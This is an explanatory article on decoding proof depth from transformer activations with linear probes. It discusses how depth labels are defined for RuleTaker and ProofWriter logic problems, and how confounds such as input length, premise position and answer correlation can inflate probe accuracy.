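# Control tasks and confounds when decoding proof depth from transformer activations

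## Proof depth, hidden states and probes

Depth decoding is a technique for studying what happens inside a language model when it works on logic problems. Researchers give the model problems, record the numbers it computes while processing the text (its activations), and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers how many steps of deduction each problem takes. A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the step count, but not what that information is. Problems with more steps are often longer, and the activations can encode length even if the model deduces nothing.

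Probing is older than today's language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place its most productive years between 2016 and 2019, when researchers searched activations for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. They add that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

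### A deduction in two rounds

The problems in this research contain everything needed to solve them. A theory is a list of facts and if-then rules that the model receives in its input, in plain English. Each fact or rule is a premise. The query is a statement whose truth the model must decide from the theory. A very small problem looks like this:

- Fact: Erin is cold.
- Rule: Cold people are rough.
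- Rule: Rough people are white.
- Query: Erin is white.

Forward chaining settles the query by applying every rule whose conditions are met, adding the conclusions to the list of known statements, and repeating until a round adds nothing new. The list starts with one statement, "Erin is cold". In round 1, the rule about cold people applies and adds "Erin is rough". The rule about rough people does not apply until round 2, because each round uses only the statements that were on the list when it began. In round 2, that rule adds "Erin is white", which is the query. Round 3 adds nothing, so the procedure stops.

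The proof is the chain from "Erin is cold" through "Erin is rough" to "Erin is white". Proof depth is the number of rule applications on the longest chain from facts to conclusion within one proof, so here it is 2. The query "Erin is cold" would have depth 0, since the model could look it up. "Erin is kind" does not appear in any round and has no proof. "Erin is white" has exactly one proof, so its depth is unambiguous. When a query has several proofs of different depths, researchers have to choose which depth to use as the label.

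### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

Most depth labels come from two related datasets. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced the first, RuleTaker, in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. Their program draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random, runs forward chaining until no new facts follow, selects queries, and uses templates to turn everything into English. In one of their examples, which has the same structure as Erin's problem, Bob is big, big people are rough, all rough people are green, and the query is "Bob is green".

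RuleTaker consists of five sets of 100,000 examples each, with maximum query depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. For each theory, the program picks a true query at every depth up to the maximum and makes a false one by negating a conclusion of the same depth. It also adds an equal number of queries about statements that the theory does not prove. Under the closed-world assumption, these statements count as false because the theory cannot prove them.

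In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) reworked this material and added all possible proofs for every provable query. They also made a version with an open-world assumption, under which an unprovable statement may be labelled "unknown". The queries have proof depths of at most 5, but the theories have further implications with depths of up to 10.

In one of their worked examples, Charlie is blue, blue people are kind, and kind people are young, so Charlie is young. The theory also says that Charlie is big and that big, young people are quiet, so Charlie is quiet. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, a 2022 paper, distinguishes proof depth from the closely related proof length, which is the number of sentences from the theory that the proof uses. Charlie's proof has depth 3 and length 5, while Erin's has depth 2 and length 3.

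The two datasets differ in how they treat queries that have no proof. RuleTaker assigns them a depth based on where the attempted proof fails, while Tafjord and colleagues mostly report them under "N/A". A probe trained on RuleTaker's labels therefore has to predict the depth of failed proof attempts as well as of proofs.

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, do well on these problems. Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, on queries up to depth 3, and it answered 97.6 per cent of depth-5 queries correctly. They claimed only that the model reproduced the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner, and left open whether it was reasoning. Its answers alone cannot settle that question, which is one reason to study the model's intermediate computations.

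### What a probe reads

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens and processing the result. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. In a large model, a hidden state has several thousand entries, and a problem of 100 tokens yields 4,000 hidden states if the model has 40 layers.

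The mixing step is attention. For each pair of tokens, the layer computes attention weights, which set how much information flows from one token into the other's vector. A layer usually has several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own weights. Most current language models are causal, meaning that a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In such a model, the token "rough" in Erin's second rule can receive information from the fact and the first rule, but the fact cannot receive information from either rule.

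Many probes read the last token of the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probing study of how models encode the direction of cause and effect, explains that this token has access to every earlier token and that the model produces its next token from that position. If the model has computed something about the whole problem before it begins to answer, the last token is a sensible place to look for it.

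The probe itself can be very simple. With $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) gives the standard linear form:

$$P(h_t^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t^{(\ell)} + b)$$

Suppose the possible labels are the depths 0 to 5. Then $W$ has six rows, one per depth, and $b$ has six numbers. To score a depth, the probe multiplies that depth's row by the hidden state, entry by entry, sums the products, and adds the corresponding entry of $b$. The softmax function turns the six scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct depth, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

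Researchers score a probe on problems that were not in its training data. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains a separate probe for each layer on 80 per cent of the examples and tests it on the other 20 per cent. One of its targets is the nesting depth of bracket strings, which is similar to proof depth and is labelled from 0 to 10. If a task had six equally common depths, guessing would be right one time in six. Accuracy well above that level means that a linear probe can read depth, or something correlated with it, from that layer. Part of the score may also come from the probe's own training, and control tasks check for this by assigning labels at random.

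None of this requires the model to use the information. The same paper states that a linear probe tests whether hidden states represent something, whether or not the model uses it to make its prediction.

### One label per problem, or one per statement

"Depth decoding" covers two tasks, and a result on one does not carry over to the other.

In the first, each problem has one label, its query depth. Erin's problem is one training example with the label 2, and Charlie's is another with the label 3. The probe usually reads the last token. To succeed, it must compare problems with different theories, and it can use anything that varies between those theories, including their length. RuleTaker's annotations already include these labels.

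The second task labels each statement within one problem's proof. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLMs Think with DAGs*. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of arrows without loops; here the arrows run from supporting statements to the conclusion they support.) They feed the model the theory followed by one statement from the proof, without the rest of the proof, and average the hidden states over that statement's tokens. Their probe multiplies this average, $z$, by a list of weights, $w$, to get one score, $w^{\top} z$. They train it on pairs of statements from the same problem whose depths differ by exactly one level, and penalise it unless the deeper statement scores higher. They then use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, to measure how well the scores reproduce the true order within each problem.

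The probe has to put "Erin is cold", "Erin is rough" and "Erin is white" in the right order, but it does not have to predict that the problem takes two steps. The length of the theory cannot help it order the statements, because it only ranks statements that come with the same theory. Other properties of the statements, such as their wording, might still help.

Zhong and colleagues label statements by how near they are to the conclusion, so a given fact can receive a high depth. They take the longest path from a statement to the final conclusion and subtract its length from that of the longest such path in the whole proof. For Erin, this gives 0, 1 and 2, the same numbers as the rounds of forward chaining. For Charlie, it gives 0 for "Charlie is blue", 1 for "kind", 2 for "young" and 3 for "quiet". But "Charlie is big", a fact given in the theory, also receives 2 because it is one step from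 the answer.

An earlier version of the second task used attention weights instead of hidden states. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether models answer by reasoning or by using shortcuts memorised in training. They tried to recover from the attention weights which statements a proof needs and how high each one sits in the proof tree. Their classifier labels each case by looking at the most similar cases in its training data. For ProofWriter they kept only proofs of depth 0 or 1, so Erin's problem would have been too deep.

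### Layers and written steps

Proof depth is easy to confuse with network depth, the number of layers in the model. A 40-layer model sends every problem through the same 40 layers, whether the proof takes one step or five. The two could still be related if a model performed one deduction per layer or every few layers, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions that chain several relations, such as who instructs Jennifer's teacher. Altering the model's representation of the first intermediate person had the strongest effect in the first layer, while altering its representation of the second had an effect mainly in layers two and three. This suggests that the lookup advances layer by layer. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the number of layers must in the worst case grow in proportion to the number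 of steps, if the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about and the network's other dimensions stay fixed. Shortcuts with few layers may exist for some sets of relations.

Large pretrained models look less orderly. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) poses puzzles about family relationships that take two to five or more steps. It also reviews earlier work that found no evidence that models use their later layers to combine intermediate results on multi-step questions. That work averaged over all the tokens of the generated answers, so it might have missed an effect at a single token.

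Proof depth also differs from the number of reasoning steps a model writes out. The proof depth of Erin's query is 2 whether a model answers with one word or a page of reasoning. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to predict how far along a model was in its written reasoning, and found that they could recover the position, though less well in longer texts. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that models linearly encode the length of their remaining output. If a model tends to write more on deeper problems, a probe could predict depth from the expected length of the answer.

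### Two models with the same probe accuracy

Suppose two models process a set of problems in which deeper queries come with longer inputs. The first works roughly like forward chaining. Its hidden states contain "Erin is rough" by some middle layer, a later layer uses that to derive "Erin is white", and the traces of these steps differ between a two-step problem and a five-step problem. The second model never derives "Erin is rough", and its last hidden state encodes only the length of the input. A probe trained on the first model predicts depth from the traces of the deductions. A probe trained on the second predicts depth from input length, and it can reach exactly the same accuracy because length and depth rise together in this set.

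Something like the first model seems to exist. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested whether hidden states at every token of a logic problem mark intermediate statements as provable, and checked the results against a logic solver. Within the range of training depths, up to 6, the marks became clearer as the number of layers grew, and they appeared across the whole problem statement. The paper interprets them as traces of forward chaining. But a model could mark both "Erin is rough" and "Erin is white" as provable without representing the number 2 anywhere. A depth probe that succeeded on such a model might be counting the marked statements itself.

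## Which depth label to use when a query has several proofs

Two extra premises are enough to make the depth of Erin's query ambiguous:

- Fact: Erin is cold.
- Fact: Erin is kind.
- Rule: Cold people are rough.
- Rule: Rough people are white.
- Rule: Kind people are white.
- Query: Erin is white.

The query now has two proofs. One goes directly from "Erin is kind" to "Erin is white" and has depth 1. The other still passes through "Erin is rough" and has depth 2. Both are valid, but the probe's label must be a single number. Researchers could use the smallest depth, the depth of whichever proof the dataset lists, the largest depth, or the number of rule applications. In the original Erin theory all of these were 2, because the query had only one proof, a simple chain.

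### Four candidate labels

Minimal depth is the smallest proof depth among all proofs of the query, so here it is 1. It equals the forward-chaining round in which the query first appears. In round 1, the rule about cold people adds "Erin is rough" and the rule about kind people adds "Erin is white". In round 2, the rule about rough people also applies to Erin, but its conclusion has already been derived.

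The two numbers agree in every theory whose rules contain no "not". A rule can apply in a given round only if all its conditions were on the list when the round began. A statement with a proof of depth 3 therefore appears by round 3 at the latest, and a statement that first appears in round 3 cannot have a shallower proof. With $m(s)$ for the minimal depth of a statement $s$, the calculation is:

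$$m(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a fact of the theory} \\ 1 + \min\limits_{R \,\Rightarrow\, s} \; \max\limits_{c \,\in\, \text{conditions of } R} m(c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The minimum runs over all rules $R$ that can conclude $s$, because one successful rule is enough. The maximum runs over the conditions of each rule, because all of them must hold. For "Erin is white", the rule about rough people gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the rule about kind people gives 1 + 0 = 1, so the minimum is 1.

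The depth of the annotated proof is the depth of whichever proof the dataset attaches to the query. For Erin it could be 1 or 2, so two datasets with identical theories and queries could give a probe different labels.

Erin's deepest non-circular proof has depth 2. A proof is circular if a statement helps to derive itself. If circular proofs are allowed, there may be no largest depth. For example, if the theory also contained the rule "White people are rough", a proof could go from "rough" to "white" and back to "rough" any number of times.

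The last candidate is the number of rule applications in a proof. Erin's two proofs have one and two applications, the same as their depths, so they can't show how this number differs from depth. A proof with branches can:

- Facts: Dave is young. Dave is big.
- Rules: Young people are quiet. Big people are strong. Quiet, strong people are calm.
- Query: Dave is calm.

Forward chaining derives "Dave is quiet" and "Dave is strong" in round 1, and "Dave is calm" in round 2. The proof has depth 2 but uses three rule applications. If the theory also says that quiet people are patient and patient people are calm, there is a second proof, which goes from "young" through "quiet" and "patient" to "calm". It also uses three rule applications, but it has depth 3.

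| Proof | Depth | Rule applications | Proof length (sentences used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin is white, from "kind" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Erin is white, from "cold" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dave is calm, branching proof | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Dave is calm, chain | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Dave's chain is deeper than his branching proof but uses fewer sentences. Dataset descriptions do not always distinguish these quantities. For instance, *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* describes RuleTaker's proof depth as the number of deductive steps required, which is correct for a chain but not for the branching proof.

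### What RuleTaker and ProofWriter record

In RuleTaker, Clark and colleagues label each provable query with the depth of its shallowest proof tree, so Erin's query would get a 1.

ProofWriter lists every proof, so researchers can compute any of the four labels from it. When Tafjord and colleagues trained a system to write proofs, they picked at random among the shortest proofs of each query. A shortest proof may not have the minimal depth. If "shortest" means the fewest sentences, the shortest proof that Dave is calm is the chain, which has depth 3, but another proof has depth 2. A researcher who wants minimal depth should compute the depth of every listed proof and take the smallest.

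The problem affects more than a few unusual queries. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), who built *multiPRover* to generate all the proofs of a query, report that multiple proofs are more frequent at higher depths. In ProofWriter's deepest set, some queries have over 3,000 proofs. The counts get this large because the proofs of separate conditions multiply. If a rule has two conditions and each has ten proofs, the conclusion can have 100. The theories in that set also have enough implications to allow many alternative proofs, with an average of 9.8 per theory and a maximum of 21.

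Even a query with minimal depth 0 can have longer proofs. Saha and colleagues discuss a query that an earlier system, PRover, proved by looking it up among the premises. Their own system also generated larger and more complex proofs for it. If the theory about Erin kept all its rules and also stated that she is white, her query would have three proofs, with depths 0, 1 and 2. A model could then answer correctly by either looking up the answer or deriving it.

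### Queries without a proof

RuleTaker's depth labels for unprovable queries come from the failed attempts to prove them. For each attempt, Clark and colleagues take the depth of the shallowest branch that fails, then use the largest of these depths as the label.

Suppose Erin's theory also contains the rules "Big people are young", "Young people are quiet" and "Tall people are quiet", and the query is "Erin is quiet". One proof attempt goes back two rules from the query, from "quiet" to "young" to "big", and fails at depth 2 because no premise establishes that Erin is big. The other goes back one rule, from "quiet" to "tall", and fails at depth 1. The label is the larger of the two depths, 2.

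For a provable query, the depth label is a minimum over proofs and a maximum over branches, because one proof is enough but all of its branches have to succeed. For an unprovable query, the label is a maximum over attempts and a minimum over branches, because every attempt has to fail but one failed branch is enough to end an attempt. This second rule is sensible, but it measures a search backwards from the query. Forward chaining could rule out a proof of "Erin is quiet" only after its final round, and the number of rounds would depend on the deepest implication of the theory, which might have nothing to do with being quiet.

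Unprovable queries also have much lower depth labels on average than provable ones. Tafjord and colleagues report the number of test queries at each depth under RuleTaker's original labels. Their own version of the deepest test set, generated with the same settings, has about 2,000 provable queries at each depth and 8,000 unprovable queries in total. Subtracting 2,000 from each original count therefore gives a rough estimate of how many unprovable queries have each depth label.

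| RuleTaker label | Test queries | Provable (about) | Unprovable (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 2,000 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 4,434 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 2,915 | 2,000 | 900 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 4 | 2,134 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 2,003 | 2,000 | 0 |

Two thirds of the queries with label 0 have no proof, while nearly all those with label 5 have one. The average label is about 0.7 for unprovable queries and 2.5 for provable ones. A probe that detected only whether a query has a proof would therefore make predictions that correlate with depth. ProofWriter's "N/A" label avoids this problem, and researchers using RuleTaker can avoid it by excluding unprovable queries.

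Leaving them out does not remove every effect of the closed-world assumption. One of ProofWriter's example theories has a rule that people are big if they are young and not kind. To apply it to Erin, a model has to establish that nothing in the theory proves Erin kind, which may require checking every possible derivation of "Erin is kind". ProofWriter nevertheless treats "Erin is not kind" as a starting point of the proof, like a given fact, so "Erin is big" has depth 1. Tafjord and colleagues point out that checking such negative statements requires the full theory. Half of RuleTaker's examples come from theories with negation, and for these, proof depth can understate the number of forward-chaining rounds. In the Erin example, every possible derivation of "kind" has to finish before the rule can apply.

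Because of a bug, the original RuleTaker data also includes a few theories with negation that may have more than one valid assignment of truth values. In such a theory, it can be unclear whether a query is true or how deep its proof is. Tafjord and colleagues generated new theories to fix this, which is a reason to prefer their version.

### Composing rules before using a fact

Hou and colleagues removed examples with ambiguous proofs. They first re-sorted the ProofWriter problems, because the dataset groups them by the greatest depth in each set and its depth-5 group therefore contains many shallower queries. They then dropped every example whose proof tree had a loop or that had more than one annotated tree, along with a few whose annotated depth was wrong, such as trees labeled depth 5 that had only 4 nodes. This step would have removed the two-proof version of Erin's query.

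The cleaned training set has 84,568 examples of depth 0, 41,718 of depth 1 and only 5,998 of depth 5. Hou and colleagues also discarded all examples deeper than 1, about 30 per cent of the data, because even a query with a single annotated proof can be solved in more than one order. Their example is the original problem about Erin, who is cold, therefore rough, and therefore white.

Forward chaining starts with the fact and applies the rules one after the other. A model could instead use rule composition, which first combines the two rules into a new one, "Cold people are white", and then applies it to "Erin is cold" to get the answer. This method uses the fact last and never produces the statement "Erin is rough". The height of "Erin is cold" in the proof tree therefore depends on which order the model follows, and Hou and colleagues write that they do not know which one it is.

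A causal model could realistically compose the two rules. If both rules come before the fact in the input, the hidden states at the rules cannot contain anything about Erin being cold, but they could still contain the combined rule. ProofWriter's sample inputs list facts and rules in mixed order, so the rules may come before or after the fact.

For Erin's two rules, the order changes which intermediate statements appear but not how long the work takes: one round to combine the rules and one to apply the result, against two rounds of forward chaining. With longer chains the two methods diverge. Take a chain of eight rules that leads from "cold" to some final property. Forward chaining needs eight rounds, because each rule has to wait for the conclusion of the one before it. Composition can work on all the rules at once:

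- Round 1 combines neighbouring rules in pairs and turns eight rules into four.
- Round 2 turns the four into two.
- Round 3 turns the two into one, which leads directly from "cold" to the final property.
- Round 4 applies this rule to the fact.

A chain of $n$ rules takes $n$ rounds of forward chaining but only $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ rounds of composition, where the brackets mean rounding up. A query that needs a chain of eight rules has proof depth 8 in either case, but if a model used composition, no part of its computation would take eight successive steps.

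Restricting the data to depths 0 and 1 removes this ambiguity, since there is only one way to combine one rule with its facts. It also removes all multi-step queries, so a probe trained on the remaining data can separate lookup from a single inference but cannot show whether the model distinguishes two steps from five. Another option is to drop queries with several proofs. These are more common at higher depths, so the filter is likely to remove a larger share of the deep queries than of the shallow ones, and the deep queries that remain come from theories with unusually few alternative proofs.

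### Labels for the statements inside a proof

Zhong and colleagues kept the deeper proofs and labelled the statements inside them. With $d(v)$ for the number of steps on the longest path from statement $v$ to the final conclusion, and $D$ for the largest such number in the proof, the label is:

$$\text{depth}(v) = D - d(v)$$

They explain the choice with a ProofWriter theory of 14 facts and 9 rules about four people. The query is "Fiona is nice", and its proof needs only one of the facts and five of the rules:

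- Fact: Fiona is cold.
- Cold people are green.
- Green people are young.
- Green, young people are smart.
- Smart people are red.
- Green, red people are nice.

"Fiona is green" supports three other statements. It leads to "young", it combines with "young" to give "smart", and it combines with "red" to give "nice". It is therefore one step from the conclusion, "nice", by the direct route and four steps by the route through "young", "smart" and "red". The table shows how the labels would change if the formula used shortest paths.

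| Statement about Fiona | Longest path to "nice" | Label used | Label with shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| green | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| young | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| smart | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| red | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| nice | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Labeling by shortest path would rank "young" below "green", although "young" follows from "green". It would also give "green" the same depth as "red", although "red" takes three more inferences. Labeling by longest path matches the order in which forward chaining derives the statements, one per round.

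Fiona's proof happens to suit this label, because all six statements lie on one longest path. The label behaves differently when a proof uses a given fact late, as Charlie's proof does with "Charlie is big". The same thing happens if the last rule of Erin's theory needs two conditions:

- Facts: Erin is cold. Erin is kind.
- Rules: Cold people are rough. Rough, kind people are white.
- Query: Erin is white.

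Here "cold" gets 0, "rough" gets 1 and "white" gets 2. "Kind" also gets 1, even though, unlike "rough", it needs no inference. In a proof of depth 5 whose last rule uses a given fact, that fact would get 4.

An alternative label counts upwards from the facts. Each given fact gets 0, and each conclusion gets one more than the highest label among the statements that directly support it. A statement's label is therefore the number of inferences on the longest path leading to it, and "kind" gets 0. The label of Zhong and colleagues is never lower, because any path from a fact through a statement to the conclusion has at most $D$ steps, so the part below the statement has at most $D - d(v)$. The two labels agree exactly for statements on a longest path through the proof.

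Counting back from the conclusion also makes the label depend on the query, which Zhong and colleagues leave out of the model's input in their main experiments. Suppose the last Erin theory also contains the rules "Kind people are gentle" and "Gentle, cold people are strong". For the query "Erin is white", "cold" gets 0 and "kind" gets 1. For the query "Erin is strong", the labels are swapped, because "kind" starts the chain and "cold" enters only at the last step. The model's input for each statement is the same under both queries, so the hidden states are also the same, and the probe must rank the two statements the same way both times. It will be wrong for one of the queries, however much information about the theory the model encodes. Labels that count up from the facts avoid this conflict, because both statements get 0 for both queries.

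The longest-path label measures a statement's position relative to a goal, so it is reasonable to use if the model has been given the goal. It is less suitable for measuring how much inference a statement requires. A probe that predicts this label well could be detecting derivation, relevance to likely conclusions, or both.

### What each algorithm would lead a probe to find

A depth label is only useful if researchers can say what a model would have to compute for a probe to find it. Before training a probe, they can list the algorithms the model might run and work out how many successive steps each would take to answer a query. The next table does this for three algorithms, assuming each follows the quickest proof available to it and spends no steps on irrelevant premises.

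| Query | Forward chaining | Composition, then the facts | One rule application at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin is white (two proofs) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dave is calm | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chain of 4 rules | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Chain of 5 rules | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Chain of 8 rules | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The forward-chaining column is the minimal depth. This is the right label if a model derives statements in parallel rounds and its hidden states encode the round in which the query is derived. The last column is the number of rule applications, which would be the right label for a model that applies rules one at a time. The two columns differ only for Dave, because his is the only query with a branching proof.

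Composition fits neither label. For Dave, a model can insert the rules for "quiet" and "strong" into the third rule in a single round, which gives "Young, big people are calm". Chains of five to eight rules all take four rounds, so a probe that decodes the number of rounds should confuse these depths with each other. But on chains of one to five rules, the range that the datasets' queries cover, composition takes 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 rounds, which rises almost in step with proof depth. A high correlation between a probe's predictions and the depth label would be compatible with both forward chaining and composition, and telling them apart requires longer chains. Even on longer chains, a high correlation would not rule out composition, since a model could compose eight rules in four rounds and still keep a record of how many rules it had combined.

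The depth of the deepest non-circular proof does not match any column. For the two-proof Erin theory, this depth is 2, but none of the three algorithms needs a second step. A model would have to follow the longer proof after it already had the answer. Exhaustive forward chaining does something like this, since it continues until no new statements appear, but it runs the same number of rounds for every query about a given theory. A probe that read only that number could not distinguish a depth-1 query from a depth-5 query about the same theory.

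Minimal depth is the most defensible default label for query depth. It is defined for every provable query, does not depend on which proof an annotator listed, and corresponds to an algorithm that a transformer could plausibly run. Researchers who use it should exclude unprovable queries and, at least at first, theories with negation.

Hou and colleagues also left out queries with several proofs, which gives clean training labels. But on queries with a single unbranched proof, minimal depth, annotated depth, deepest depth and the number of rule applications are all equal, so a probe's success there is not evidence for one over another. Queries with branches or several proofs are better kept for testing. For example, a probe trained on simple chains could be tested on the two-proof Erin theory. If the model uses forward chaining and the probe decodes the round, the prediction should be 1.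 If the prediction is 2, the model may have worked through the longer proof anyway, or the probe may never have detected inference and may have predicted a higher number because the theory now has five premises instead of three.

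## Surface quantities that rise with proof depth

If a probe responds to the number of premises instead of to inference, its score depends on how closely premise count follows depth in the test problems. Here is an invented data set of 200 problems, with counts chosen to keep the arithmetic easy:

| | Short input | Long input |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Depth 3 | 10 | 90 |

Answering "depth 1" for every short input and "depth 3" for every long one gets 180 of the 200 problems right, or 90 per cent, without reading the premises. Guessing without looking at the length would give 50 per cent. A probe that detected only length would also score 90 per cent. It would get the 10 long depth-1 problems and the 10 short depth-3 problems wrong, but readers can't tell from the overall score which problems it missed.

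Length is a confound in this data set because it correlates with the depth label and could explain the probe's success. Some confounds follow from the nature of proofs, so every data set has them to some degree. Others come from how researchers wrote the program that generates the problems, and a different program can remove them.

### Input length and the number of facts and rules

A proof of depth $n$ contains at least $n$ rule applications. In a theory about one person, these use $n$ different rules, because each rule has one conclusion and a non-circular chain never derives the same statement twice. The proof also needs a fact to start from. A depth-1 query therefore needs at least two premises, and a depth-5 query at least six. (In a theory about several people, one rule can serve repeatedly. With the rule "Anyone a kind person likes is kind", forward chaining can derive that Dave is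 kind because Erin likes him, and then that Fiona is kind because Dave likes her.)

This sets a minimum length for deep problems but no maximum for shallow ones. A generator can add fifty irrelevant facts to a depth-1 problem and make it longer than most depth-5 problems. The generator therefore mostly determines whether length correlates with depth in a given data set.

RuleTaker's generator controls for length fairly well. It draws queries of every depth from the same theory, so length cannot be used to distinguish a depth-1 query from a depth-5 query within one of its sets. Pooling the five sets could bring back the correlation between length and depth. Depth-5 queries come only from the deepest set, whose theories must be large enough to contain a five-step proof, while many of the shallow queries would come from sets without that requirement.

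A benchmark from 2026 shows how strong the correlation can get. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, generated 2,400 problems in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The depths are the even numbers from 0 to 22. These are the median sizes at four of them:

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Tokens |
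|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 133 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 197 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 22 | 2,424.5 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

A simple chain of depth 22 needs 22 rules, but the median program has over 2,400. Most of the excess comes from branching. The generator gives a typical rule two or more conditions, then builds a rule for each condition, and so on down to the facts. One branch has to reach the full depth, while the others stop at random, so each extra level multiplies the number of rules. The generator also leaves out anything that the deepest proof does not use, so no shallow problem is long. Depth and context length correlate at $r = 0.97$.

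Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran into the same problem when studying the accuracy of models' answers rather than probes. The accuracy of eight language models fell as depth increased, and even the best, GPT-5.5, got only 67 per cent right at depth 20, where chance is 50 per cent. To separate the effects of depth and length, they fitted a regression with both. Each coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of a correct answer when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. For the four models that they later tested again, the coefficient was −1.48 for length and −0.15 for depth, and only the depth coefficient was not statistically significant. Depth and length move together so closely that very few problems show what happens when only one of them changes, and noise can shift the estimated effect from one to the other. The small coefficient for depth is therefore weak evidence that depth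 hardly matters.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues then generated problems in which queries of different depths share the same program. The original Erin theory could be used this way, with the three queries "Erin is white", "Erin is rough" and "Erin is cold". They built 50 programs with a maximum depth of 10 and asked one provable and one unprovable query at each of six depths, for a total of 600 problems. The correlation between depth and length fell to 0.0003. In the new regression, the coefficients were −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, both significant.

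| Depth | Original: median tokens | Original: accuracy | Shared context: median tokens | Shared context: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 2,604 | 85.5% |
| 4 | 350.5 | 97.8% | 2,604 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 2,604 | 76.5% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 2,604 | 68.3% |

In the original problems, accuracy falls by 29 percentage points between depths 0 and 10. It still falls by 17 percentage points when length is held constant, so length had masked a real effect of depth in the first regression.

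Even with a shared context, the number of premises a query needs still correlates with depth: the depth-10 query needs more of them than the depth-2 query. This number is not the same as depth, as Dave's two proofs showed, but it isn't a surface feature, since a model has to find the proof before it can count its premises.

Length also correlates with difficulty outside this kind of puzzle. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) reports that models generally fail more often on problems with longer statements and longer reference solutions, but leaves open whether length contributes to the difficulty or is only a proxy for mathematical complexity. If hidden states encode how hard a problem looks, a depth probe could also use that to predict the right label.

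### The position of the query and of the needed premises

Prompts usually present the theory first and the query last, so the theory's length determines the query's position. If length correlates with proof depth, query position does too. The last token's position also depends on length, so a probe that reads that token has the same confound. Putting the query first would make its position constant, but the last token would still come later in longer prompts.

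The positions of the needed premises can vary with depth even if all inputs have the same length. Suppose a theory has $N$ premises in random order and a proof uses $k$ of them. The average distance between the first and the last needed premise is

$$\frac{(k-1)(N+1)}{k+1}$$

In a theory of 20 premises, the average distance between the two premises of a depth-1 chain is 7 places, and between the first and last of the six premises in a depth-5 chain it is 15. Shuffling the premises does not prevent this, because deeper chains need more of them.

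If the generator printed the premises in the order in which the proof uses them, a probe for statement depth would only have to detect each premise's position in the text. Al-Negheimish and colleagues prevent this cruder confound by shuffling all their facts and rules for each program.

A model cannot use the spread of the needed premises unless it can at least roughly identify them, which it might do by matching words.

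### Word overlap between the query and the premises

A query with minimal depth 0 appears word for word in the theory, so a text search can separate depth 0 from all greater depths perfectly. This follows from the definition of depth 0, so no data generator can avoid it. A high score on a data set that contains only depths 0 and 1 could come entirely from such a search.

Beyond depth 0, overlap is less informative. "Erin" and "white" both occur in the original theory, but in different premises. Recognising a depth-1 query would require finding a rule that concludes the query and checking that all the rule's conditions are facts, which is the inference itself. The remaining surface cues are accidents of random generation. If many rules conclude that someone is white, one of them will probably apply in an early round. Deep queries would then tend to concern properties that few rules conclude,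 so the number of times "white" occurs would carry some information about depth.

Surface text can reveal a lot about the answer. *JustLogic* (2025) is a benchmark of generated deduction problems whose answers are True, False or Uncertain, so random guessing gets one in three right. One rule tested in the paper answers Uncertain if the query's proposition does not occur in the paragraph, and otherwise chooses between True and False by the wording of the negations. It was right 71.8 per cent of the time. A simple classifier given only the query reached 63.2 per cent. Another, given word counts from the paragraph and the query, reached only 37 per cent, so vocabulary alone reveals little about the answer here.

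### The true/false answer

A probe can use the answer to predict depth when the two correlate, as they do in RuleTaker. Even if researchers balance the correct answers at each depth, the model's own answers may still vary with depth. Al-Negheimish and colleagues included equal numbers of provable and unprovable queries at every depth, but beyond depth 10 several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, increasingly answered "unprovable". A probe applied where such a model gives its answer could do better than chance by detecting the coming "unprovable" and predicting a greater depth, even though the correct answers don't correlate with depth.

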